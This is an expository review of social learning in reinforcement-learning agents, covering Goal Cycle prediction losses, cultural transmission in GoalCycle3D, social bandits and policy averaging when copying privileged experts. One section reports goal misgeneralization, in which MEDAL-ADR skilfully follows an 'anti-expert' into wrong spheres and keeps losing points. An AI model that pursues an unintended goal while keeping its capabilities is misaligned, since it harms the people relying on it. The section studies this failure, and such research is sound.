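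Q-learning instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. Early in training the estimates are small random numbers. Moving each estimate towards the next one then links each situation to the one that follows, so the network may learn a little about how the world changes.

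This does not last, because all the estimates shrink towards zero as zero rewards continue. The target when the novice sees the open door is then $0+\gamma\cdot 0=0$. A network that outputs zero everywhere meets this target without distinguishing the open door from a blank wall, so it gets no training signal for learning how the door came to be open.

The first tile in Goal Cycle always gives a reward, so Goal Cycle is not quite such a case. But $R_t$ includes only future rewards. Once a novice has learned to take its first point and stop, $R_t$ is zero at every later step, which is when the experts walk their circuit in view. If the novice happens to step onto a second tile, it gets a signal, but on average that signal discourages it from trying again.

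### Predicting the next observation

The remedy of Ndousse and colleagues is to give the novice a second task that produces an error whether or not there is a reward. Their novices trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. The network turns each image into a compact internal representation, and a recurrent layer carries information over from earlier images. The policy reads its action from this representation. The researchers added a branch that takes the same representation, together with the chosen action, and outputs a prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ of the next image. Training then also reduces the average prediction error,

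$$L_{\text{aux}}=\frac1T\sum_t\left|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\right|.$$

Suppose again that an expert does something the novice has not seen before. The predicted image is wrong, so the error is above zero and its gradient changes both the prediction branch and the shared layers. Because the expert appears in the next image, the network can predict that image well only if its representation contains information about where the expert is going. The novice never receives the expert's observations or actions, only its own view of the expert.

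The policy still learns from the novice's own rewards, and this loss has no term for following other agents, so the novice has to discover by trial that going where a blue agent goes tends to bring reward. Prediction makes this discovery easier because the policy can already react to the expert's movements by the time a useful reward arrives.

To test whether predicting the future matters, the researchers trained other novices whose extra branch had to reproduce the current image instead of the next one. This also forces the network to represent the expert's position, but not how the expert moves.

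### Results from five seeds

In the second experiment, all the agents could see the tiles but not the order. A novice usually trained beside two experts for 1.5 million episodes, which took about 30 hours on the researchers' desktop computer. They ran each method five times, each with a different random seed. The experts apparently kept training too, at a tenth of the novices' learning rate.

| Novice | Extra task | Outcome |
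|---|---|---|
| Alone | Predict next image | All seeds stop after one tile, for a return of 1 at most |
| With experts | None | All seeds stop after one tile, for a return of 1 at most |
| With experts | Reproduce current image | Better than the two above, below next-image prediction |
| With experts | Predict next image | Four of five seeds earn more than the experts |
| With imperfect experts | Predict next image | One of five seeds earns more than its experts |

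Neither the experts nor the prediction task was enough alone. Solitary novices, which had the same network and prediction loss but no experts to watch, ended at a return of 1. So did novices that could see experts but did not have the prediction task.

With both, each seed either reached the experts' level or failed to learn at all, so Ndousse and colleagues did not give confidence intervals. On their own, four successes in five seeds are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 99 per cent. The contrast with the other novices is more convincing. If the four successes were equally likely to occur in any of the fifteen seeds in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, the chance of all four occurring in the fourth row would be 5 in 1,365, or about 0.4 per cent.

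The 2021 version is inconsistent about which extra task was responsible for the success. Its text names next-image prediction, but the caption below the training curves attributes the four successful seeds to the reconstruction loss. The caption in the 2020 version attributes them to prediction. The 2021 appendix also uses the reconstruction label for agents whose next-image prediction error it plots, and for an architecture with "next state prediction" layers. The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake, and the four seeds almost certainly used prediction.

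Only one novice in five overtook an imperfect expert, though on average these novices still earned more than solitary ones. Imperfect experts make more mistakes, which should make them easier to overtake, but their movements are also less reliable evidence about the order, and this second effect may have been larger. The difference between four seeds in five and one in five could also be chance. If expert quality made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about one time in five.

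### Taking the habit of following to new layouts

Ndousse and colleagues tested whether their trained novices had learned to take cues from experts or had learned only the three-tile task. They moved the novices, without further training, into unfamiliar environments with experts that could already navigate them. Novices that had learned to use expert cues should cope with the change as long as new experts are present, while the others should struggle.

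The first had four goal tiles. With six possible cycles, even an agent that explores as carefully as possible makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Each mistake loses 2.5 points compared with a correct visit, so the average loss is 3.75 points, three times as much as with three tiles. The experts from the three-tile grid received large negative scores because they repeatedly went to tiles in the wrong order. In training they had learned that a single test is enough to identify the cycle, which is not true with four tiles. Novices trained with the prediction loss watched the new experts and continued to earn high returns.

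The second environment, Four Rooms, is a 17 by 17 grid with walls and one goal, hidden in one of sixteen corners. The reward for finding the goal falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode. The three-tile experts did moderately well, but the novices that had once followed them did better by following an expert that knew Four Rooms. The comparison favours the novices, because the three-tile experts had learned in an environment that never required them to follow anyone.

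The scores in these tests are averages over the best three of five seeds, which leaves out any seed that failed to learn. The tests therefore show how far a successful follower's skill extends, but give little evidence of how often training will produce such a follower.

The 2021 version adds a maze of 19 by 19 tiles. In one test there, two randomly moving agents accompanied the experts, and the novices still did better than the comparison agents, so they had evidently not learned to follow whatever moved. Ndousse and colleagues also trained agents by behavioural cloning, using recordings of experts in the three-tile task. These clones failed in the new environments, whereas the social learners could watch what the expert there was doing.

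### Training partly alone

Ndousse had suggested in a post that novices be tested without their experts, to see whether a high return reflected any skill beyond following. Ndousse and colleagues did this throughout the training of one successful seed. For about the first 500,000 episodes, this novice performed well alone, because it had learned in the presence of experts to work out the order for itself. It did poorly with four tiles, even when it could watch experts.

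Then the pattern reversed as the novice came to rely on the experts. Its performance with four tiles rose, and its performance alone collapsed. It stopped trying tiles when no expert was in view. One would expect this change from the arithmetic. Learning to guess brings the novice level with its experts, and learning to wait takes it slightly further, so training on return alone will eventually favour waiting. The novice may gain as little as a fraction of a point per episode, and it loses the ability to act by itself.

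The researchers then went back to the same novice at about 500,000 episodes and, from that point, trained it alone in 75 per cent of episodes and with experts in the other 25 per cent. It kept its ability to solve the three-tile task alone and still learned to use experts in the four-tile task. When alone, it earned higher returns than novices that had only trained alone.

Those solitary novices are a weak baseline, however, because they never got past the first tile. The experts had learned the task without an expert to watch, by training with a penalty that rose in stages. A novice can therefore overcome the barrier of a high penalty by watching experts or by starting with a lower penalty. The evidence for the mixed schedule also comes from a single seed, which had already succeeded.

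### Other ways to make a novice attend

A prediction loss is not always necessary. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with PPO and no extra loss. They replaced the repeating cycle of goals with a longer, non-repeating sequence, so that there was always more to discover. Each agent had several attempts at the same layout. During training it shared the grid with an oracle, an agent with access to the full state. The researchers corrupted part of the oracle's information so that it sometimes made mistakes. The chance of seeing the oracle fell from 1 on the first attempt to 0 on the last.

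At test time, the best agent of the previous generation took the oracle's place. Successive generations improved, and they outperformed agents that learned alone with the same total experience. In a simpler task, working out a hidden sequence of digits, later generations did better than the oracles from training. An agent that receives its own reward for each digit can keep the correct digits in another agent's sequence and replace the wrong ones.

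In the digit task, oracles that were too accurate led to worse results in later generations, which seems at odds with the results Ndousse and colleagues got with imperfect experts. Cook and colleagues think that agents trained with such oracles relied on them too much and did not learn to explore. If the oracles were too random, agents did not learn to use other agents at all. In the navigation task, the best oracles were more accurate than in the digit task, though still imperfect, probably because finding and following another agent is harder to learn there. The two studies measured different things, since Ndousse and colleagues compared novices with the experts beside them, while Cook and colleagues looked at what agents could add after the oracle had gone.

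The agents of Cook and colleagues succeeded without a prediction loss, but they also had a different memory architecture and a built-in schedule of solitary practice, so it is unclear which difference made the loss unnecessary. Their success does show that the zero-gradient problem is specific to some designs and that others can avoid it. If an agent occasionally earns a reward while near an expert, that reward provides a learning signal for an ordinary policy gradient.

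The prediction loss is not always enough, either. Ye and colleagues tried a version of it in their Minecraft-style game, using a branch that predicted only information about the other players. Novices trained with an expert and the extra loss averaged 15.44 achievements, the same as novices that could not see the expert. When several agents learned together from scratch, without experts, those with the loss did worse on almost every achievement.

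The likely reason is that the agents in this game did not stay near each other, and a novice can learn from the loss only about agents within its field of view. Ye and colleagues therefore added a reward for staying close. The agents learned to stay together, but their rewards from the game itself fell. Staying close to another agent takes time away from exploring and gathering resources, and the novices gained nothing that made up for it. In Goal Cycle all agents need to visit the same three tiles, so a novice can watch an expert without losing much time.

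Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, took a different approach and rewarded agents for attending to the same things. Each agent's network has an attention layer that produces a map of weights, one for every square of the grid, which sum to one. The layer passes on mainly the squares with high weights. At every step, the researchers compared the agents' maps using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, and gave each agent a larger bonus the more closely the maps agreed. They raised the bonus's coefficient from zero to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps because the maps are mostly noise early in training.

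The bonus is an ordinary reward, so an agent can let its attention differ from the others' for a while if doing so earns more task reward. It also does not have to copy actions. A novice may look at the key because the expert is looking at it, and then find its own way there.

In the test with an expert, agents had to complete six steps in a fixed order: collect a key, unlock a door with it, fetch a ball, open a box, put the ball down and walk to a goal. Two novices shared the grid with one trained expert. The novices learned faster than agents that started without an expert, even with only the attention layer. Adding the bonus made them learn faster still. Each curve averages five sets of agents.

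This result concerns the speed of learning more than the final level. All agents saw the whole grid, so the expert had no hidden information about the goal, and the novices' difficulty was finding a long sequence of actions that leads to a reward. Lee and colleagues did not test the bonus in Goal Cycle. The prediction loss only requires a novice to watch another agent's movements, but to calculate the bonus, the training program has to read the expert's attention map from its network. For a human expert, someone would first have to estimate where the person is looking, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

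## When the expert leaves or leads the wrong way

In Goal Cycle, one novice trained by Ndousse and colleagues kept earning high returns beside experts while it lost the ability to act without them, so its returns with experts present did not reveal the loss. To find out whether a novice knows the goal or only follows an agent that does, researchers have to intervene partway through, by removing the expert or making it lead the wrong way, and a team at Google DeepMind did both.

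### Goal Cycle in three dimensions

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Goal Cycle as a 3D physical simulation called GoalCycle3D. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. As in the original game, the agent earns 1 point for its first sphere and for each later one in the hidden order. It loses 1 point for a wrong sphere, then continues as if that sphere were its first.

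Both directions round the cycle count as correct, so with $n$ spheres a complete order picked at random is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order from the start, so a novice cannot gain an advantage by letting the expert guess first, as it could in the original game. The novice senses the world through 196 rays, which detect what they hit and how far away it is. It also receives its latest reward as an input, so it can tell whether it has just gained or lost a point.

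A bot that knows only part of the order scores much lower than one that knows all of it. If it circles three of five spheres in the right sequence, it gains 2 points per lap and loses 1 when it completes the lap, a net gain of a third of a point per visit. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* gives average scores for such bots in flat worlds 32 metres wide: 8.3 for three spheres, 12.6 for four and 23.5 for the full cycle of five.

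### Measuring what the novice retains

Bhoopchand and colleagues test the same trained agent under three conditions. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be its score when the expert stays for the whole episode, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score when the expert never appears. If $E$ is the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission is

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

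A perfect follower with no memory scores $E$ with the expert present, half of $E$ if the expert leaves halfway, and nothing alone, so its value is 0.75. An agent that follows the expert and then repeats the route alone has a value of 1. An agent that can work out the order alone has a value of 0, however high its score, because the expert adds nothing to that score.

The team's earlier paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, acknowledges a limitation of the measure. An agent that earns 80 per cent of the expert's score when the expert stays and 70 per cent when the expert leaves halfway also gets a value of 0.75, although it remembers a good deal. The team therefore tested memory directly as well.

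### What the training needed

As in the grid worlds, the novice trains on its own score alone. Besides the expert itself, the method has four ingredients.

The first is memory, in the form of a recurrent network. Another is expert dropout, in which the expert vanishes and reappears at random moments within an episode. By the end of training, the average number of these switches ranged from 2 to 40 per 1,800-step episode. Borsa and colleagues had also hidden their expert for part of training, which taught the novice to search alone. When the expert disappears mid-episode, the novice can do better than search, because it may already have seen the route.

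The attention loss trains the network to predict where the expert is relative to the novice. It resembles the prediction task of Ndousse and colleagues, but covers only the other agent's current position. In the team's tests, predicting the current position worked better than predicting an earlier or later one. Calculating the loss requires the expert's true position during training, but the trained agent doesn't need it.

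The last ingredient, automatic domain randomisation, varies the worlds and adjusts their difficulty to the novice. Seven settings control features such as world size, obstacle density and bot speed. The program widens a setting's range when transmission at the edge of that range exceeds 0.85, and narrows it when transmission there falls below 0.75.

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the ingredients in turn and trained each version with ten random seeds. They used small worlds with five spheres for the first four comparisons below and complex worlds for the other two.

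| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert | Score of 0; the agent learns to avoid the spheres |
| No memory | Score of 0 |
| No attention loss | Score of 0 |
| Expert always present | Learns faster but transmits less; cannot repeat the route alone |
| Full range of worlds from the start | Lower score and transmission than with gradual widening |
| Only the hardest worlds | Hardly learns |

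Without an expert, the agent gets stuck in the same way as the solitary novices in Goal Cycle. The results without memory or the attention loss show that an expert's presence alone is not enough to prevent this. But the list of ingredients is specific to this environment and learning algorithm. Cook and colleagues trained agents to follow successfully on a grid without an extra loss, and Bhoopchand and colleagues expect the attention loss to be unnecessary in simple enough worlds or with a stronger algorithm.

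### From following to overtaking

In one experiment, the team left out the adjustable difficulty and trained a novice only in small, empty worlds with four spheres. Transmission first rose to 0.75 as the novice learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember the route. Transmission then fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the novice had learned to test the spheres and work out the cycle by itself.

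This novice ended up better than its expert, a bot that walks through the centre of every sphere. The novice found that touching the edge is enough, so it completed the cycle more efficiently. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without an expert never scored, so the novice had to follow the expert before it could become independent.

The successful seed in Goal Cycle changed in the opposite direction, from working alone to relying on experts. Expert dropout is a likely reason for the difference. The 3D novice regularly had to play without the bot, so working out the order itself kept earning points. The Goal Cycle novice always trained with experts until the researchers began training it partly alone.

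The DeepMind team then deliberately prevented the final stage. It explained in its earlier paper that it wanted to study transmission, and that following an expert remains worthwhile only while the expert knows something the novice cannot easily find out. The team preserved that advantage by making the worlds harder as the novice improved. Its main agent, MEDAL-ADR (named after its components), therefore still depended on an expert to show it the order.

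### How long the route lasts

To test memory, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran ten consecutive trials of 900 steps in the same world, with the expert present only in the first. MEDAL-ADR kept solving the task throughout the second trial and did well for several more, even though its training episodes had lasted only as long as two trials. The version trained with the expert always present could not keep solving the task after the expert left.

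The expert in these tests was either a bot or a replayed recording of a person. Transmission reached 0.85 with recorded human demonstrations on four-sphere tasks in empty worlds, although the agent had never trained with four spheres. Transmission was lower with five spheres. All the recordings came from one member of the team, so we can learn little from them about how the agent would cope with the variety of human players.

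As tasks became harder, the agent's memory of the route failed before its ability to follow the expert did. In flat, empty worlds with five spheres, the agent remembered every type of route perfectly. With six spheres and routes that crossed themselves many times, it still followed perfectly but did not remember the whole route. In the earlier paper, the most rugged and cluttered worlds had a similar effect.

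The agent could still have achieved these scores by working out the order itself, needing another agent nearby only to get it started. Because the order is correct in either direction, the researchers recorded whether the agent used the direction the expert demonstrated. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle the agent made went in the expert's direction. An agent that found the order independently should have gone the other way about half the time.

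The agent had therefore learned from the expert, but it may have learned either the order of the spheres or a path through space. Moving the spheres when the expert leaves would help distinguish the two. An agent that knew the order would go to the new positions, while one that had memorised a path would go to the old ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it, so it is unknown whether the agent learned the hidden goal or only a route that satisfied it.

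### A guide that visits the spheres in a bad order

Bhoopchand and colleagues also had the bot demonstrate an incorrect route for half an episode and then disappear. The agent followed the bot into the wrong spheres and kept repeating the route after the bot had gone.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the agent's response to a bad guide more systematically. It paired MEDAL-ADR with an expert, a bot that moved at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. The worlds were 32 metres wide, with obstacles and five spheres, and the bot stayed for the whole episode. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds.

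The agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first attempt when it was with the expert. When it was with the anti-expert, it followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next and kept losing points. It ended with a substantially negative score, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually finishes with 0 or 1.

An agent that follows the anti-expert earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for each wrong sphere after it, so its score after $k$ spheres is $2-k$. After 20 visits, its score is $-18$, compared with 20 for an agent that follows an expert.

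Shah and colleagues compared this with an ordinary breakdown. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. It earned little reward, but its score did not become strongly negative. The agent following the anti-expert lost much more because it still navigated skilfully around obstacles and reached the wrong spheres efficiently.

### A wrong goal, a wrong belief or a missing skill

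Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case where a model in a new setting keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The reward function was correct throughout training. But whenever the bot was visible, copying it earned the same points as visiting the spheres in the right order, because the bot never got the order wrong, so training did not favour either behaviour.

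Their definition concerns behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal, so the experiment allows other descriptions of what the agent had learned. The agent may have been pursuing points while treating the bot as infallible, which would produce the same path as a goal of copying the bot. Its own rewards were among its inputs, so it could in principle have noticed that the bot was misleading it. In training, however, losing a point had never been a sign that the bot was a bad guide, so the agent had no occasion to learn that inference.

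The agent may also have lacked the skill to do better. Shah and colleagues would have preferred it to stop following and explore, but MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. Under their definition, an agent has an ability if a little further training brings it out, but they don't describe testing this agent that way.

But a missing skill can't be the whole explanation, because the agent could have limited its losses by staying away from the spheres, which takes no knowledge of the order. The team's earlier paper also shows an episode in which the bot walked a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. By then, the agent had seen enough to continue correctly, as it normally did when a bot left, but it followed the bot into the wrong spheres. This is a single episode, but it suggests that a visible guide overrode what the agent remembered.

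MEDAL-ADR repeated a wrong route after the bot had gone, which rules out the explanation that it was simply staying near the other agent. Its return also rose and fell with the expert's, so the return an agent gets by matching an expert can depend entirely on the expert's quality.

Shah and colleagues deliberately constructed many of their examples of misgeneralization, but this one came from an agent built for other purposes. It shows that training can produce such agents unintentionally, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

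### Learning from guides that make mistakes

In the earlier paper, MEDAL-ADR tolerated noisy experts, though it had never trained with one. It could still follow the expert successfully when up to 50 per cent of the expert's movement was noise, and could remember the route at up to 30 per cent. Noise obscures a good route, which is a different problem from an anti-expert clearly showing a bad one.

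Shah et al. and Bhoopchand et al. both recommend training with a wider range of partners, including some that are unreliable or have other aims. Neither group tried this on MEDAL-ADR, but Shah et al. did test the general idea in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent has to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far end of the level in training, the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, that modest variation was enough for the agent to learn to go to the coin wherever it was.

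The fruit task with opposed interests suggests the same thing, since Borsa and colleagues' novices had faced that conflict in training and learned not to copy. But as Shah and colleagues note, designers have to anticipate which differences will matter later.

Unreliable guides matter even more when each learner teaches the next. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed replacing their scripted bots with earlier generations of agents, but a chain of agents like MEDAL-ADR would probably pass on wrong routes along with right ones. Cook and colleagues' agents, however, improved over generations, probably because they trained beside a fallible oracle and had to check its example against their own rewards.

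### Experts in an open world

Ye and colleagues applied the transmission measure to their Minecraft-style survival game, where novices had gained nothing from seeing an expert. In an added condition, the expert disappeared from the novice's view after 50 steps of each episode. Novices in this condition averaged 14.68 achievements, or 15.12 when trained with a prediction loss, while those that never saw the expert averaged 15.44.

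The resulting transmission values were $-0.056\pm0.083$ without the prediction loss and $-0.010\pm0.080$ with it, so neither differs clearly from zero. They are not quite comparable to the DeepMind values, because Bhoopchand and colleagues placed one trained agent in three situations, while Ye and colleagues trained separate agents under each condition. The values from Ye and colleagues therefore show whether watching an expert during training improves the result, and are weaker evidence of what an agent picks up within an episode.

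Agents did help one another by changing the game world. An agent needs a crafting table to make tools, and it can use one that another agent built. In groups of four that learned together without experts, an agent used its own table less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if it chose at random among equally available tables. These groups averaged about as many achievements as lone agents, but they more often reached difficult ones, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal.

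Novices can get this help without watching anyone. In the trials with experts, Ye and colleagues made the expert invisible to the solitary novices but left it active in the world, so those novices could use its tools too. The comparison therefore isolates the value of seeing the expert, which was close to zero.

### Choosing whom to follow

MEDAL-ADR had one guide at a time and no practice judging it. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, studied a learner among other agents of unknown quality. The learner faces a multi-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a slot machine with several arms, each with random payouts around its own unknown average. It sees which arms the other agents pull but not what they win. Some of these agents may be experts, some may choose at random, and others may have different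 goals from the learner.

A learner can judge another agent by comparing its choices with the learner's own experience, but at first the learner has very little. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore also use the entropy of each agent's policy, which they estimate from the agent's choices without drawing on the learner's experience. Entropy is high for an agent that pulls arms at random and low for one that has settled on a favourite. They also calculate how far each estimated policy diverges from a reference policy, which brings in the learner's own view of the arms. They combine the two quantities into a "free energy", a term borrowed from physics for a balance between expected gain and the penalty for departing from a starting policy.

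A small example shows why the learner needs both. Suppose its own experience favours the first of three arms, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One agent pulls the first arm 90 per cent of the time, another pulls the second arm just as often, and a third chooses at random. The first two agents split their remaining pulls evenly between the other two arms.

| Observed agent | Entropy | Divergence from the learner's policy | Sum |
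|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the first arm | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Prefers the second arm | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| Chooses at random | 1.10 | 0.14 | 1.24 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first agent from the second, because both are equally decisive. Divergence alone slightly favours the random agent, whose choices never strongly contradict the learner's. The equally weighted sum, used only for illustration, favours the agent that prefers the first arm. An anti-expert would look like the agent that prefers the second arm. It is as decisive as an expert, and the learner can detect it only from the rewards the learner itself receives.

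Mirzaei and colleagues proved that their learner converges to the optimal policy. In their simulations, it found the useful agents even when others were random or poor. It also learned faster alongside agents that shared its aims but were not yet experts, where most competing methods failed.

Performance is measured by regret, the difference between what the best arm would have earned on average and what the learner earned. The learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so its average regret per trial shrinks towards zero. A good learner can achieve this alone in a bandit with fixed arms. Other agents help it lose less while it learns, but they do not improve its final performance.

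The learner can test its guides because the best arm stays the same and its own evidence accumulates. In GoalCycle3D, the order changes every episode, so a novice has to judge its guide from the few rewards it has received in that episode. It would need to learn from earlier episodes, with both good and bad guides, how many lost points should make it stop following.

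## Copying an expert that can see the goal: the lighthouse and the poisoned doors

The followers in Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D could watch a guide while they acted. A cloned novice has learned to copy an expert's actions, but it acts alone, without the information the expert used to choose them.

Designers often accept this handicap because an expert with full information is easy to build in a simulator. Song and colleagues add that imitating such an expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without access to the hidden state. Weihs and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, cloning such an expert leads to policy averaging, which can earn far less reward than the best policy limited to the imitator's information.

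### Why a cloned novice learns an average

Let $s$ be the full state and $o=f(s)$ the part that the novice observes, including anything it remembers. The expert takes action $a$ with probability $\pi^E(a\mid s)$, and the novice takes it with probability $\pi(a\mid o)$. Cloning minimises the cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic loss of Foster and colleagues averaged over the training states:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[-\sum_a \pi^E(a\mid S)\,\log\pi(a\mid f(S))\Big],$$

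where $\mu$ is the distribution of states $S$ in the training data.

Suppose the novice's model can represent every policy that depends only on $o$. It can then set its action probabilities separately for each observation, so we need to look at only one. Among the training states that look like $o$, let $\mu(s\mid o)$ be the share in which the true state is $s$. The loss at $o$ is

$$-\sum_s \mu(s\mid o)\sum_a \pi^E(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid o).$$

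These states look identical to the novice, so $\log\pi(a\mid o)$ has the same value in all of them and can come out of the sum over $s$:

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\,\log\pi(a\mid o),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s\mu(s\mid o)\,\pi^E(a\mid s).$$

The new quantity $\bar\pi$ is the expert's average behaviour over all the states that look like $o$. The loss now equals the entropy of $\bar\pi$, which the novice cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\bar\pi$ and $\pi$. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The best imitator is therefore

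$$\pi^{\mathrm{IL}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\pi^E(a\mid S)\;\big|\;f(S)=o\big].$$

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this policy averaging with three states that look alike to the novice and make up 30, 10 and 60 per cent of the cases. If the expert takes a different action in each, the novice takes those actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in all three states.

The proof does not involve reward. The copy is perfect if the expert's choice depends only on things the novice can observe. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state this condition as a requirement that, given what the novice observes, the expert's action is independent of everything else the expert observes. When the condition fails, the novice gets whatever reward the average happens to produce.

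### A corridor with the goal at one end

In the lighthouse example of Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. Let the squares run from $-10$ to $10$, and let the novice see one square to either side and remember everything it has seen and done.

The expert knows which end is right and walks there in 10 steps.

Without that knowledge, the best policy is to pick a side, say the right, and walk to square 9, where the agent can see the end. Half the time the goal is at that end, and the walk takes 10 steps. Otherwise the agent turns round and walks 19 squares to the other end, for a total of 28 steps. The average of 19 steps is the restricted optimum.

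The cloned novice does much worse. Until it has seen an end, the goal is on the left in half of the states that match its observations and on the right in the other half. The expert moves toward the goal in each state, so the novice learns to go left or right with equal probability at every square. Seeing either end reveals where the goal is, and from then on the novice copies the expert exactly.

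To find how long the coin-tossing lasts, let $h(x)$ be the expected number of steps from square $x$ until the novice reaches square 9 or $-9$. Each step takes it left or right with equal probability, so

$$h(x)=1+\tfrac12h(x-1)+\tfrac12h(x+1),\qquad h(9)=h(-9)=0.$$

The solution is $h(x)=81-x^2$, which gives 81 steps from the middle. After that, the goal is one step away half the time and 19 steps away otherwise, an average of 10. The perfect imitator therefore needs 91 steps on average.

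With half-width $N$ and sight radius $i$, the same argument gives $2N-i$ steps for the best uninformed policy and $(N-i)^2+N$ for the imitator. For a half-width of 10, the averages are:

| Sight radius | Expert | Best uninformed policy | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 59 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The imitator falls further behind the best uninformed policy when it has to travel farther before seeing anything useful. With a half-width of 20 and a sight radius of 1, the best uninformed policy takes 39 steps and the imitator takes 381.

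The novice lacks two habits: keeping to one direction, and turning back if the goal isn't at that end. The expert never had to turn back. The training loss even penalizes the first habit. Before an end is in view, choosing a direction by coin toss has a loss of 0.69 per step. A policy that goes right with probability 0.99 would find the goal much sooner, but its loss is 2.31 because it gives almost no probability to the expert's action when the goal is on the left.

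A novice that always took its more probable action, instead of drawing one at random, could avoid the problem if every tie broke the same way. In practice, small training errors would break ties differently from square to square, and the novice might move back and forth between two squares forever.

The calculation assumes that all states are equally common in the training data, so the novice's earlier steps give no clue to the goal. In recordings of the expert, the earlier steps would give a clue, and a novice trained on those recordings could fall into latching. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) also describes averaged novices as dithering between hypotheses, but it reports that imitation on the novice's own histories can teach exploration.

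### Doors that punish a guess

The second example from Weihs and colleagues has four doors. The first has a lock with a ten-digit code that is the same in every episode. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 59,049 possible codes. The right code earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives 2 points, and each of the other two takes away 2.

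The expert knows which door is good and earns 2 points. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to enter the code and earn 1. The cloned novice has seen the expert open each unlocked door equally often and never the locked one. It therefore picks an unlocked door at random and earns, on average,

$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}\approx-0.67.$$

With $n$ doors, the imitator averages $-2(n-3)/(n-1)$, which is $-1.56$ for ten doors and approaches $-2$ as $n$ grows. It would do better to enter a wrong code. The restricted optimum remains 1.

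Of the 2.67 points between expert and imitator, only 1 is due to the missing information, and the other 1.67 are due to cloning. More recordings only make the novice's estimate of the average more accurate, so they cannot recover those 1.67 points. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) formally shows that a policy distilled from a fully informed expert can likewise remain strictly suboptimal even with infinite data.

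DAgger does not remove the problem either, because the expert's labels depend on the same hidden information. When the novice has to choose a door, the expert still labels each unlocked door as the right choice a third of the time.

### What trained novices earned

Weihs and colleagues trained novices on the four doors with 15 methods, running each method 50 times with randomly chosen settings. They scored each method by the expected result of the best of ten such runs after about 300,000 steps. Cloning from recordings scored $-0.62$ and DAgger scored $-0.59$. Both are slightly above the theoretical $-0.67$, as one would expect from a score based on the best of ten runs.

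With reinforcement learning alone, the novice learned to avoid the unlocked doors but did not find the code, and it scored 0. A fixed mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning scored $-0.59$, no better than imitation alone. When reinforcement learning followed a phase of imitation, scores ranged from $-0.50$ to $-0.17$, still worse than reinforcement learning alone. These novices first had to unlearn opening unlocked doors.

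In a second study, Weihs and colleagues extended the lighthouse to a square grid with a reward in one of the four corners, and varied how much further the expert could see than the novice. Each expert followed the best policy for its own range of sight. The researchers trained 25 novices for each combination of ranges and tested each on 200 episodes. Novices came close to the restricted optimum when they saw as far as the expert, but were much slower when the expert saw even a little further.

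Beyond that, the pattern was irregular, and the largest differences in how far the expert and novice could see did not always produce the slowest novices. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which changed as the novices learned because their own actions generated it. Some runs also failed when the expert and novice could see equally far. At one intermediate range, only 52 per cent of these imitators came within 5 per cent of the optimum, so hidden information was not the only obstacle.

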